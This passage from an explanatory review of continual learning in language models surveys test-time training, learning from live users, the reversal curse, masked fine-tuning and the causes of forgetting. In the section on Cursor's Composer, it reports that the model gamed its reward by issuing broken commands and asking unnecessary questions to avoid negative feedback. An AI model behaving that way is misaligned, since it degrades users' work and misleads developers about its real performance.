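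Training an ordinarily pretrained model during use doesn't help much, because pretraining optimizes the weights to predict well as they are, not as they change. Tandon and colleagues therefore train the starting weights W₀ to predict well while being updated. For each training text, they run the whole series of updates, add up the losses along the way, and adjust W₀ to reduce the total. This requires computing how a change in W₀ would alter every later gradient step. In a small demonstration with the attention layers removed, test-time training barely helped without this preparation, but with it the model predicted almost as well as one with full attention.

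Tandon and colleagues update only the feedforward layers in the last quarter of the network's blocks. They give each of those blocks a second feedforward layer that stays fixed, to preserve what the model learned in pretraining. Attention covers only the most recent 8,000 tokens, so the model can retain older information only in the updated weights.

The largest model, with 3 billion weights, predicted text slightly better than a standard transformer at every context length up to 128,000 tokens, and ran 2.7 times faster at 128,000 tokens. Earlier fast alternatives to full attention predicted worse relative to it as the text got longer.

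But the model was very bad at finding exact details. A standard transformer found a passkey hidden in a 128,000-token text 99% of the time, while the test-time trained model found it 6% of the time. The test-time trained model's success rate was 46% at 16,000 tokens, 24% at 32,000 and 13% at 64,000. These rates are close to the share of the text that fits in its 8,000-token attention window, which is 50% at 16,000 tokens and halves each time the text doubles in length. The model apparently retained almost no passkeys once they had left the window. Its weights must have kept something useful for prediction, perhaps the subject and style of the book, but exact details such as an invoice number would still need to be stored in notes.

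In these tests, the model also started each new text from W₀, so nothing carried over between texts. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) aims to make some changes last longer than others. It compares a language model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but can't form lasting new ones. It describes a transformer as having just two speeds of learning, with attention adapting to every token and the feedforward weights never changing after training.

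Behrouz and colleagues fill the gap with a series of feedforward blocks that update at different rates. Suppose an agent reads 30,000 tokens a day, and its three blocks update every 1,000, 100,000 and 10 million tokens. The first would change 30 times a day, the second about twice a week and the third about once a year. The fast block could pick up the details of this morning's task and soon lose them, while the slow one would keep whatever had proved useful for months. The model can partly recover what a fast block loses if a slower block still holds it.

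Hope, a model by Behrouz and colleagues, combines these blocks with a component that learns to modify itself. They report promising results in learning new languages, sorting text into a growing number of categories, and answering questions about new material. They call their designs proofs of concept, and a much longer trial would be needed to show whether the slow blocks accumulate expertise.

### Which loss works best

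Several of these experiments changed only the loss. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained Cartridges on the same self-written conversations, once with each loss. For translation from Kalamang, distillation scored 33.5 and next-token prediction 24.9, on a scale that measures overlap with a correct translation. Charakorn and colleagues also found that distillation mattered for Doc-to-LoRA. An earlier system that trained a similar second network by next-token prediction gave shorter answers that left out more of the correct information.

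Test-time training gave the opposite result. Older versions gave each layer the local task of recalling a stored value from its key. Tandon and colleagues place Nested Learning in this family. In a model with 760 million weights, replacing the local tasks with next-token prediction reduced the loss on new text from 2.819 to 2.806. The gain is small, but Tandon and colleagues regard differences above 0.001 as meaningful. Next-token prediction may have done better partly because the test measured next-token prediction.

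Distillation seems better than next-token prediction when the model can already use the document in its context, because the teacher's probabilities contain more information than the text does. Next-token prediction works well when there is no such teacher. Even distillation depends on it, since the teacher got its abilities from next-token pretraining and its targets are probabilities for the next token. These results are evidence against the claim that next-token prediction must be replaced before a model can learn after release. They don't answer Sutton's complaint that prediction gives a model no goal, because almost all of the experiments tested whether the model could learn the contents of a text.

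### Learning from live users

The best-known system in production does have a limited goal. Cursor trains Composer, the model behind its programming assistant, on how customers respond to its work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a company post from March 2026, describes the process. The customer's editor records what the customer does with Composer's work. Cursor turns these records into rewards, trains Composer on them by reinforcement learning, and releases the new version. The cycle can take as little as five hours.

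Cursor trains on feedback from real users rather than simulated ones because, it argues, the person directing a programming task is much harder to simulate than the computer. Because the training cycles are short, most of the feedback is about a version of the model very close to the one being trained. The data are therefore nearly on-policy, which may help limit forgetting.

According to daily.dev's summary of the post, the process used billions of tokens from real sessions. Customers kept Composer 1.5's edits 2.28% more often, sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and waited 10.3% less. These gains are modest, but they were measured on customers' own work. They also show that a company can change a commercial model's weights several times a day without ruining the product.

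Cursor's method of training Composer is close to what Silver and Sutton proposed, since the reward depends on what happened to the code and not on a rater's opinion of it. But Composer also learned to exploit the reward, which is a familiar problem. It issued broken commands because these let it avoid negative rewards, and it put off risky edits by asking unnecessary questions, since customers can't reject an edit it never made. Cursor found both habits, but it has little time to notice the next one when the model changes every five hours.

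A reward measures only how well a piece of work turned out, while a user's reply can also explain what the agent should have done differently, such as "you should have read the test file first." Wang and colleagues (2026) use this kind of feedback to train OpenClaw agents with hindsight-guided on-policy distillation. The teacher is the model with hindsight from the user's reply, and the student is the model as it was when it answered. Training on the agent's own answer can then make skipping the test file less likely while leaving the good parts of the answer mostly unchanged. The loss is a form of distillation, so this method also works through next-token probabilities.

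Cursor's process also differs from what Patel wanted in that it pools feedback from many customers. Composer can learn from this what programmers in general dislike, but it isn't designed to learn how one company's code fits together. The start-up Trajectory, which uses feedback from customers' own work, comes closer.

It is also unclear how much of what Composer learns from its users lasts. Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026 and announced Composer 2.5 in May, and built both on the same checkpoint of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If Cursor restarts from Kimi's weights for each major version, what Composer learned from live users reaches the next version only through the data and methods that Cursor kept. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* gives Composer 2.5's size as 1.04 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for each token, so it is hundreds of times larger than the models in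 most of the experiments above.

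## Whether next-token training takes in new facts poorly

Ordinary fine-tuning on a new document did badly in several of the experiments described above. When Zweiger and colleagues trained a model on single passages, for example, its accuracy on questions about them rose by less than one percentage point. Some researchers blame the next-token loss, because they think models trained with it learn too little from each new text. This claim is narrower than Sutton's or Byrnes's and easier to test.

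### Facts that go in one way round

Suppose a developer trains a model on one new sentence about a film, "Mara Quill directs Harbour Nine". If we treat the name and the title as single tokens, the loss is

L = −log p(Quill) − log p(directs | Quill) − log p(Harbour Nine | Quill directs)

The last term contains the new fact, and gradient descent reduces it by making the title more likely after the name. But to answer a user who asks who directs Harbour Nine, the model must assign a high probability to Quill given Harbour Nine, and the loss has no term for that probability.

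We might expect the second probability to follow from the first, because Bayes' rule connects them. Suppose there are 1,000 directors and 1,000 films, all equally likely at first, and training raises the probability of Harbour Nine given Quill from 0.001 to 0.9. If the model obeyed Bayes' rule, then

p(Quill | Harbour Nine) = (0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 999 × 0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.47

which is a large increase from 0.001. However, a transformer doesn't calculate one probability from the other. It computes each of them from a different piece of text, and nothing in the loss penalises it if the two are inconsistent.

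*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that models fine-tuned on facts stated in one order could almost never answer questions that reversed it. The researchers invented facts about fictitious celebrities, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", and fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings that kept the same order. When a question followed the order of the training text, the largest model gave the right name 96.7% of the time and the right description 50.0% of the time. When the question reversed the order, it was right at most 0.1% of the time. On reversed questions about the name-first facts, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models and more data did not help, nor did adding examples of other facts in both orders.

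GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because Berglund and colleagues didn't know what text GPT-4 had trained on.

The models could easily reverse a statement that was in their context window. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the gradient update is "myopic", meaning that it changes how the model represents Uriah Hawthorne to make *Abyssal Melodies* easier to predict, but need not change how the model represents *Abyssal Melodies*.

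Pretraining on the internet partly hides this weakness because people write about well-known facts in every order. A model that keeps learning after release would often have to learn a fact from a single memo that states it once.

### The order of prediction

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, treat reversal as one case of a more general problem. A model can predict the tokens of a text in any order. Three tokens have six possible orders, and D tokens have D! of them. In probability theory, all the orders give the same probability for the whole text, but next-token training uses only one. Kitouni and colleagues propose to average over all of them:

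L = −E_σ [Σₜ log p(x_σ(t) | x_σ(1), …, x_σ(t−1))]

where σ is a random order. In some orders Harbour Nine comes before Quill, so the loss now includes the missing term. In practice, the training program hides a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all of them, and the model learns to fill in the blanks.

In a test with made-up pairs of keys and values, a model trained on next-token prediction could give the value for every key, but never the key for a value. Training with a random share of the tokens hidden worked perfectly in both directions, while hiding a fixed share, as BERT did, gave just over 20% accuracy in each. Training on reversed copies of the text didn't help, because it also reversed the tokens within each key and value. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) avoids that problem by reversing the text but keeping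 names and similar phrases intact, which doubles the number of training tokens.

A model might pass such a test by treating every relation as symmetrical, although "Alice likes Bob" does not imply that Bob likes Alice. Kitouni and colleagues checked for this with chains of three names, and models trained with random masking passed that test too.

Masked training had a much smaller advantage on real text. Kitouni and colleagues trained models with 100 million weights on Wikipedia passages and asked them questions in both directions. The next-token model answered 14% of forward questions and 4.3% of backward ones, while the randomly masked model answered 11% and 7.9%. The averages are 9.2% and 9.5%, so masking mostly traded forward accuracy for backward accuracy. Masked training is also harder. In a test on invented biographies, the masked model mastered forward questions early, but it reached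 only 68% on backward questions after improving for a long time.

The order of prediction only partly explains why masking helps. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, point out that filling the blank in "___ is B" teaches a model to recover A when the blank comes first. A reversed question has the form "B is ___", which the model may never have been trained on. They prove for a one-layer model that training on the first form also helps with the second, because the transformer uses the same weights to store the link between A and B wherever the two words appear. Experiments with large models were consistent with this account. The architecture therefore seems to matter as well as the loss.

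### Filling in blanks in new documents

A model that learns from one company's documents has little text but can train on it many times. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* that masked diffusion models did significantly better than next-token models in this situation, given plenty of computing power. A masked diffusion model trains by filling in blanks in text, and generates text by starting with a row of blanks and filling in a few at a time.

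In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model with 1.7 billion weights on 10 billion tokens of Python code, making roughly 150 passes through the data, or about 1.5 trillion tokens in total. The model overtook a comparable next-token model on standard programming tests. Adding random noise to a next-token model's inputs or weights helped it when data were scarce, but didn't close the gap. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that diffusion gets more out of repeated data by using more computation.

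Both of these comparisons concern pretraining. Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025) tested how well already trained models learn new facts, in *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*. They wrote forward and backward questions about 94 Wikipedia extracts on recent events, each about 120 tokens long. One forward question was in which decade a certain mosque in Altadena began, and one backward question was which mosque Altadena was home to. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary next-token model, and LLaDA, a masked diffusion model of about the same size. The scores below are the percentage of words in the correct answer that also appeared in the model's answer.

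| Model and training | Forward questions | Backward questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, no fine-tuning | 16.4 | 12.7 |
| Llama, original text only | 37.7 | 28.2 |
| Llama, with reverse training | 60.9 | 42.5 |
| Llama, with paraphrases in the same order | 68.5 | 39.6 |
| Llama, with paraphrases in a different order | 72.1 | 62.8 |
| LLaDA, original text only | 90.8 | 77.8 |
| Llama, masked fine-tuning on the original text only | 98.0 | 93.0 |

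Paraphrases helped Llama a lot with forward questions, but they helped little with backward ones unless they reordered the information. LLaDA did well without paraphrases. Llama's gap between forward and backward questions was even larger on invented biographies, where it scored 96.2 on forward questions and 0.1 on backward ones after training with paraphrases that kept the original order.

The last row of the table, masked fine-tuning, is the most informative because it uses the ordinary model and its usual loss. The prompt contains the document with random tokens blanked out and an instruction to restore it. The target is the complete document, which the model learns to produce by next-token prediction. For the invented film, the prompt might contain "___ directs Harbour Nine", and the target would be "Mara Quill directs Harbour Nine". When the model predicts the director's name, the title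 is already in its context, which supplies the term that ordinary training leaves out.

Pan and colleagues checked whether the improvement came simply from putting varied text in front of the document. When they replaced the partly hidden copy with random tokens, accuracy fell to the level of ordinary fine-tuning. When the prompt contained a complete copy, the model could just repeat it and learned nothing.

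Ordinary fine-tuning on a single version of a text teaches a model new facts poorly, but a developer can correct this without replacing next-token prediction. The choice of which words the model can see when it predicts each token seems to matter more than whether it is trained to predict the next one.

It is uncertain how well this would work on a larger scale, since the Wikipedia extracts come to only about 11,000 tokens and the ordinary models had between 3 and 8 billion weights. Pan and colleagues also reported each model's score from the point in training where it did best on the test questions, which inflates the scores of all the methods. Masking helped less with skills than with facts. When they trained two models on worked solutions to maths problems, masking beat ordinary fine-tuning by 0.3 to 4.9 percentage points.

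Masked fine-tuning also takes about twice as much computation per step, because the model reads both the damaged and the complete document. Pan and colleagues argue that faster learning makes up for this, but their fitted curves don't clearly support that. On forward questions about the Wikipedia extracts, masked fine-tuning took about 310 steps to get 63% of the way to its final score, while training with paraphrases took about 145. The projected final score for masked fine-tuning was much higher, though, so it may still be the better use of the computation.

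### The same facts in the weights and in context

If a model can reverse a statement it has just read, a developer might do better to leave new facts in the context window than to fine-tune the model on them. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two options in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put the documents in its context, then asked the same multiple-choice questions in both cases.

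The model answered reversed questions about the fictitious celebrities from the earlier experiment almost perfectly when the documents were in context. After fine-tuning, it got almost none right, although random guessing among the four options would have got a quarter right. It did worse than chance because it tended to choose names that had been targets in training, whatever the question.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested the model on simple logical arguments with invented words. For example, it had to conclude from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" that all troff are yomp. The model did better than chance after fine-tuning on such statements, but much better when they were in its context. The same was true when it had to apply a simple procedure, resembling the rules for finding a derivative, in new combinations.

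A more realistic test used 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of real ones so that the model couldn't rely on what it already knew. Putting the articles in context still worked better overall than fine-tuning, but by a smaller margin. Fine-tuning now produced some correct reversals, probably because other facts in the articles supported the same conclusions. If the articles say that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, a model has more than one way to connect eagles with birds. The reversal curse may be less severe when a model learns a whole subject than when it learns isolated facts.

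The hardest questions were about categories that the articles described only by naming the larger category each belonged to. The model had to infer everything else from that. Putting the articles in context barely helped with these questions, so it didn't solve every problem that fine-tuning had.

These results make it harder to argue that real learning requires a change in weights. Byrnes may be right that months of study require new weights, but for deductions of one or two steps, ordinary fine-tuning worked worse than keeping the text in context. For the largest datasets, however, Lampinen and colleagues put only one document in eight in the context, partly because the documents interfered with one another as the context grew. They tested only one model, which is now old, and they note that their use of nonsense words may have affected the results.

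Lampinen and colleagues then combined fine-tuning with in-context learning. They gave a model the training documents in context and had it write rephrasings, reversals and other consequences of the facts in them. They added this text to the training set and fine-tuned on everything. The fine-tuned model now did much better, and in many cases better than the model with the documents in context. The added text contains no new information about the world, but it states outright what the originals only imply, so next-token training can teach those implications directly. SEAL's self-edits use the same idea, with an outer loop to improve the generated text.

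### Rewriting the text

A company would need to do this with large collections of documents. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to turn 1.3 million tokens of text into 455 million tokens of new text, then continued pretraining Llama 3 8B on the new text with the ordinary next-token loss. GPT-4 first listed the people, places and other things mentioned in each document, then wrote about how they were related. A passage about the studio behind Harbour Nine, for example, might mention the film first and Quill afterwards.

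Accuracy on comprehension questions rose steadily with the logarithm of the amount of new text. According to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which describes the same experiment, training on all 455 million tokens and then answering from memory gave the model 80% of the improvement it would get from having the source documents available when it answered.

It was also expensive, because the new text was 350 times as long as the original. At that rate, a company with 10 million tokens of documents would need 3.5 billion tokens, and more whenever the documents changed. Because improvement was logarithmic in the amount of text, each doubling added about the same number of points, and each further point took more text than the one before. GPT-4 was also a much stronger model than the one that learned from it, so some of the benefit may have come from GPT-4's greater ability to interpret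 the documents.

Paraphrasing alone probably would not have worked as well. Pan and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the benefit of paraphrases levelled off at about ten per text, when the model still did worse than it could by looking the answer up. Text that connects one fact with another seems to keep helping for longer.

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) let the model come up with its own ways of studying the material. They trained models with 8 billion weights on the source documents for two tests. The models scored 66% on factual questions about Wikipedia, compared with about 16% after ordinary fine-tuning. On questions about company finances, the score rose from about 10% to 26%. These relative gains are large, but a finance assistant would still need to look things up if it got three in four questions wrong after studying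 the documents that contain the answers.

Rewriting and masked fine-tuning both reduce the problem by giving the model more varied practice on the same facts. Masking is much easier to prepare, since blanking out words doesn't require understanding them. Rewriting can also draw conclusions from several documents, which masking a single document can't do. Neither method stops the new training from weakening older abilities.

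### New facts and false answers

Learning a new fact may also make a model less reliable about other facts. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on questions and answers, varying how many of the answers were new to the model. The models learned the new answers significantly more slowly than answers consistent with their existing knowledge. As they learned the new answers, their tendency to hallucinate, or state falsehoods as facts, increased in proportion.

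Suppose the training data include the fact that Mara Quill was born in Tallinn, and the model has no information about her. The loss falls only if the model learns to answer "Tallinn" anyway. It may learn this fact, but it may also learn to name a city when it has no information about someone's birthplace.

Two later studies, both described in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), give some support to this explanation. Kang and colleagues (2024) found that a fine-tuned model responds to questions it can't answer in the way its training examples responded to unfamiliar questions. Sun and colleagues (2025) found that newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts. Gemini's preference for names it had seen as targets, in the test by Lampinen and colleagues, looks like another example of the effect Sun and colleagues found.

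Gekhman and colleagues conclude that models acquire most of their facts in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use those facts. That may be too pessimistic about continued training in general, since their experiment used questions and answers, whereas Yang and colleagues trained on a large amount of connected text. But the conclusion is still a serious problem for a system that updates itself on short exchanges with users, where much of the information will be new to it. Some remedies researchers have tried encourage a model to rely more on what it learned in pretraining, which would be of limited use when it has to learn new facts.

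A different loss would probably not remove this risk either. A model trained to fill in blanks also has to pick a word when it has no basis for the choice. Training on examples in which the right response is to admit not knowing, or to check a source, might help more.

### A planning failure with a different cause

Critics of next-token prediction often cite another experiment, from *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024). The model is given a map in which several separate paths lead out from one starting point, and it has to write out the route to the end of one of them. The map lists the links in random order. For example, if the two paths are S, A, B, C and S, D, E, F, and the goal is C, the correct answer is S, A, B, C.

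Only the first step is difficult. To choose A rather than D, the model has to trace the path back from C to S. After that, it can look up which point follows A and which follows B.

Training normally uses teacher forcing, which means that the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have got them wrong. It therefore sees A when it predicts B, and B when it predicts C. It soon learns to look up the next link, which leaves almost no loss on those predictions, so they no longer train the model to trace a whole path. The first step is still a guess between two options, with a loss of log 2 (about 0.69), but the model now has to learn the entire tracing procedure from that one token.

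With two paths, a trained next-token model chooses the right one about half the time. It fails even on maps of the same size and kind as those it trained on, so a lack of similar examples doesn't explain the failure. Bachmann and Nagarajan found the same failure in transformers and in Mamba, a different architecture. It became less severe when they hid the correct earlier tokens and made the model predict several tokens of the route at once. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that this remedy did not work consistently. In experiments by Kitouni and colleagues, random masking completely solved the two-path version.

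The failure resembles the reversal curse in that what the model learns depends on which words are available when it makes a prediction. But the path-finding task isn't evidence about whether a model can learn facts after release. The whole map is in the context window, and the model doesn't need to remember any of it afterwards. The model fails to learn a procedure, even with plenty of examples during ordinary training. A model could be good at finding paths and bad at remembering new facts, or the reverse.

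The experiment may be relevant to a model that learns skills after release by copying records of expert work. If an expert's first decision was hard and the later steps followed from it, teacher forcing could teach the model the later steps without teaching it to make the decision. The developer could put the expert's reasoning before the decision in the record. Similarly, in the path-finding task, the model could first write the route backwards from C. Every step would be easy to predict because only one link leads into each point along the way.

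## What causes forgetting when the weights change

Researchers have blamed catastrophic forgetting on the next-token loss, on training text the model would not have written itself, and on sharing weights between tasks. If the loss is the cause, a model that keeps learning needs a different one, but if the text is the cause, a developer can keep the loss and train on different text.

### How one lesson can undo another

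Suppose a small model multiplies each of two inputs by its own weight and adds the results. Both weights are 1, so for the inputs (1, 1) it correctly predicts 2. A new example has the inputs (1, 0) and the answer 3, but the model predicts 1. A gradient step of size 0.5 on half the squared error raises the first weight to 2 and doesn't change the second. The prediction for the new example improves from 1 to 2. The prediction for (1, 1) also uses the first weight, so it rises from 2 to 3 and is now wrong.

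The size of the damage is

change in old prediction = η × (error on new example) × (g_old · g_new)

where η is the step size, and g_old and g_new list how strongly each prediction depends on each weight. The dot product measures how much the two lists overlap. Here the change is 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1. With old inputs of (0, 1) the overlap would have been zero, and the old prediction would have survived. In a large network the formula holds approximately for small steps.

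A model can learn a new example without forgetting an old one that shares its weights. Weights of 3 and −1 fit both examples exactly, and gradient descent would reach them if training kept including the old example along with the new one. This is why replay mixes older material into new training. Sparse memory fine-tuning instead reduces the overlap by limiting which weights can change. Greater model size may also reduce forgetting. According to Andrew Lampinen's essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, wider networks forget less on image tasks partly because their gradients for different tasks are sparser and closer to perpendicular, which makes their dot product small.

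So shared weights explain how forgetting can happen, but not why one training method causes more of it than another in the same network.

### Staying close to the starting model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same prompts. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Because the results depend on settings such as the step size, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping older abilities. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill while scores on unrelated tests hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only by losing older abilities, most severely in mathematics.

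They then looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting under either method. The best was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on the new task:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) log[π₀(y) / π(y)]

where π₀(y) is the original model's probability for answer y and π(y) is the trained model's. This is the quantity that distillation uses as a loss, and here it measures how far training has moved the model. It is large if the trained model almost never gives an answer that the original gave often.

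Two equally accurate models can lie at very different distances from the start. Suppose a network sees a handwritten 4 and only has to get the parity right, so that "8" is also a correct answer:

| Network | "4" | "8" | "9" | KL from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Solution A | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.43 |
| Solution B | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 2.74 |

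Solutions A and B are both right 99% of the time. Reinforcement learning tends towards A because it rewards both "4" and "8", and the network already produces "4" three times as often. Supervised fine-tuning would lead to B if the labels marked every even digit as "8".

Shenfeld and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with a small network that had learned to recognise both digits and clothing. When they trained it further on digits alone, a single curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much it forgot about clothing, across all the training methods they used. The size of the changes to the weights explained at most 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

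Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated the labels that would give perfect accuracy with the smallest possible KL divergence. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is strong evidence that supervised training doesn't have to cause more forgetting, at least in a small network. But nobody could calculate such labels for an essay or a computer program. The researchers also don't know why a large shift on the new task damages performance on the old ones.

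### Answers from the model itself

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, and training makes its wrong answers less likely. Either of these differences from supervised fine-tuning could explain why the model forgets less. Shenfeld and colleagues tested them separately on the chemistry questions. In one version, the model wrote answers and trained only on the correct ones, which is ordinary fine-tuning except that the examples change as the model does. It forgot roughly as little as with full reinforcement learning. In another version, training made wrong answers less likely, but the model had written none of the answers itself. It forgot roughly as much as with supervised fine-tuning. The first version uses the next-token loss, so its result is hard to reconcile with the view that this loss causes the forgetting.

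A model's own answers apparently have to be recent for training on them to limit forgetting well. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found that models still forgot a lot when they trained on correct answers they had written before training began. Writing new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced the forgetting substantially. Chen and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning benefited from the KL penalty that developers often add to it, and found that removing the penalty made little difference in most cases.

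The advantage of reinforcement learning was theoretically surprising. Both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning reduce a KL divergence between the model and an ideal target, but in opposite directions. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, supervised fine-tuning draws its samples from the target and reinforcement learning draws them from the model. Supervised fine-tuning penalises a model for missing anything the target does, so one might expect it to preserve more old behaviour.

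Chen and colleagues simulated this with bell curves. When one curve had to represent both old and new knowledge, the supervised direction preserved slightly more of the old, losing 0.64 of its overlap with the old knowledge compared with 0.70 for the other direction. When the model had a separate curve for each, the supervised direction lost 0.12, while the other moved the new curve into place and left the old one largely intact. They argue that a language model resembles the second case because it can do many different things. That is plausible, but the simulation mainly illustrates the idea, since a real network doesn't keep its old and new skills in separate parts.

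The style of the training text may affect forgetting even when its content doesn't change much. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) started with answers by GPT-4.1 that showed concern for animals. They had either GPT-4.1 or the student, a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, rewrite those answers with fuller reasons, then trained the student on the result. The student kept more of its accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, when it trained on its own rewrites than when it trained on GPT-4.1's. Rewrites by Claude Sonnet 5 also lowered its accuracy, but rewrites by a larger Qwen model did about as little harm as the student's own. The harm therefore doesn't seem to come from the teacher's ability, and may depend on how closely the teacher's writing resembles the student's.

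However, the student took on the trained trait less strongly from its own rewrites. In a further experiment, the researchers trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on Claude's answers, mixed with the Qwen model's own replies to unrelated requests. This replay recovered most of the lost GPQA accuracy and kept the new behaviour. Sonnet's replies to the same requests did not restore the accuracy, so the benefit came from the student's own writing, not just from the variety of the requests.

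### Learning from a demonstration without copying it

Developers often have examples of good work but no automatic way to score new attempts, so they cannot use ordinary reinforcement learning. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to train on the model's own answers without such scores. The method is a form of context distillation. The student sees only the question and writes an answer. The teacher also has an expert's demonstration in its context, and training compares the two on the student's answer. The hindsight method for OpenClaw agents does much the same with a user's reply in place of the demonstration.

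On a test of choosing the right software command, the model succeeded 42% of the time by itself and every time with a demonstration in context. The model with the demonstration, which acts as the teacher, could use the expert's solution while still writing much like the original model. Its outputs stayed fairly close to the original model's, with a KL divergence of 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations.

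When Shenfeld and colleagues taught one model three skills in succession, self-distillation preserved the earlier skills, while under supervised fine-tuning each skill declined as soon as training moved to the next. They also used self-distillation to teach the model facts about natural disasters of 2025, from questions and answers based on Wikipedia articles. The model then answered 89% of new questions with every detail correct, compared with 80% after supervised fine-tuning and 9% after next-token training on the articles. On indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year, it scored 98%, compared with 80% after supervised fine-tuning.

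In the eight-method comparison, the same method had failed to learn changed Wikipedia facts. The results may differ because the disaster questions gave the model about five times as much text as the articles, so it trained on each fact in several forms.

Self-distillation requires a model that learns well from its context. It did worse than supervised fine-tuning in a model with 3 billion weights, but beat it by four points with 7 billion and by seven with 14 billion. Training took about four times as long as supervised fine-tuning. The student also picked up phrases such as "Based on the text..." from the teacher, which had a text to refer to when the student did not. The researchers fixed this by excluding the first few tokens from the loss.

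### Splitting a document

Many companies have documents but no demonstrations. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) make a teacher and a student from a single document by splitting it between sentences. The teacher reads the earlier sentences and then the next one, while the student reads only the next one.

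Suppose an article reports that Mara Quill has taken over Harbour Nine, and continues, "Harbour Nine will resume filming in May under Quill". After "under", the teacher gives "Quill" a high probability because it has read the first sentence, while the student gives it a low one, so training strengthens the link between the film and its new director. The first sentence doesn't help the teacher predict "May", so the teacher and student already agree there and the loss is close to zero. Next-token loss would still push the model towards "May". Training on the teacher's predictions is gentler, but the model can then learn the date only if a later sentence makes it relevant.

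The following scores are for Qwen2.5-7B after training on 5,000 invented news articles that contradicted what it had learned before:

| Training | New facts | Instructions | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 80.7 | 49.9 | 78.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 40.9 | 65.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |
| The same, with a KL penalty | 40.1 | 69.8 | 27.6 | 75.0 |
| The same, on the model's own rephrasings as well | 42.9 | 63.9 | 28.3 | 71.3 |
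| LoRA | 35.6 | 75.9 | 43.5 | 78.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, with a step size chosen to protect old skills | 36.3 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 81.7 |
| Split contexts, with a step size chosen the same way | 44.2 | 77.7 | 44.3 | 76.2 |

Split contexts gave the best score on new facts and did little damage to other skills. Their advantage over the KL penalty is probably smaller than it looks, because Padmanabhan and colleagues ran the penalty, the rephrasings and LoRA with the step size that suited ordinary fine-tuning. They also did not compare their method with replay, a serious omission given how well replay worked for de la Fuente and Conmy.

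The models mainly lost skills they had acquired after pretraining. Qwen2.5-7B had scored 27.4 in mathematics before post-training, so fine-tuning on the news articles erased all of its improvement. The more a model had gained on a test in post-training, the more it tended to lose, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for the fourth. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning moves a model back towards its pretrained state. This seems likely when the new material is plain documents, since training on them closely resembles pretraining.

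Their results fit less well with the idea that KL divergence determines forgetting. For the news articles, runs with a larger divergence tended to show more forgetting. For biomedical documents, the correlation was negative in three of the four cases they checked. Each correlation is based on only six runs, so this doesn't refute *RL's Razor*. But developers can't yet rely on KL divergence instead of testing the old skills.

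### Smaller steps

In November 2026, Joshi, Srebro and Malach offered a simpler explanation in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. They argue that researchers had been choosing settings for supervised fine-tuning by performance on the new task alone, which favours large steps. In the tool-use experiment from the self-distillation study, smaller steps and smaller batches lowered performance on the new task by 1.03 percentage points but preserved 9.27 points more on older tasks.

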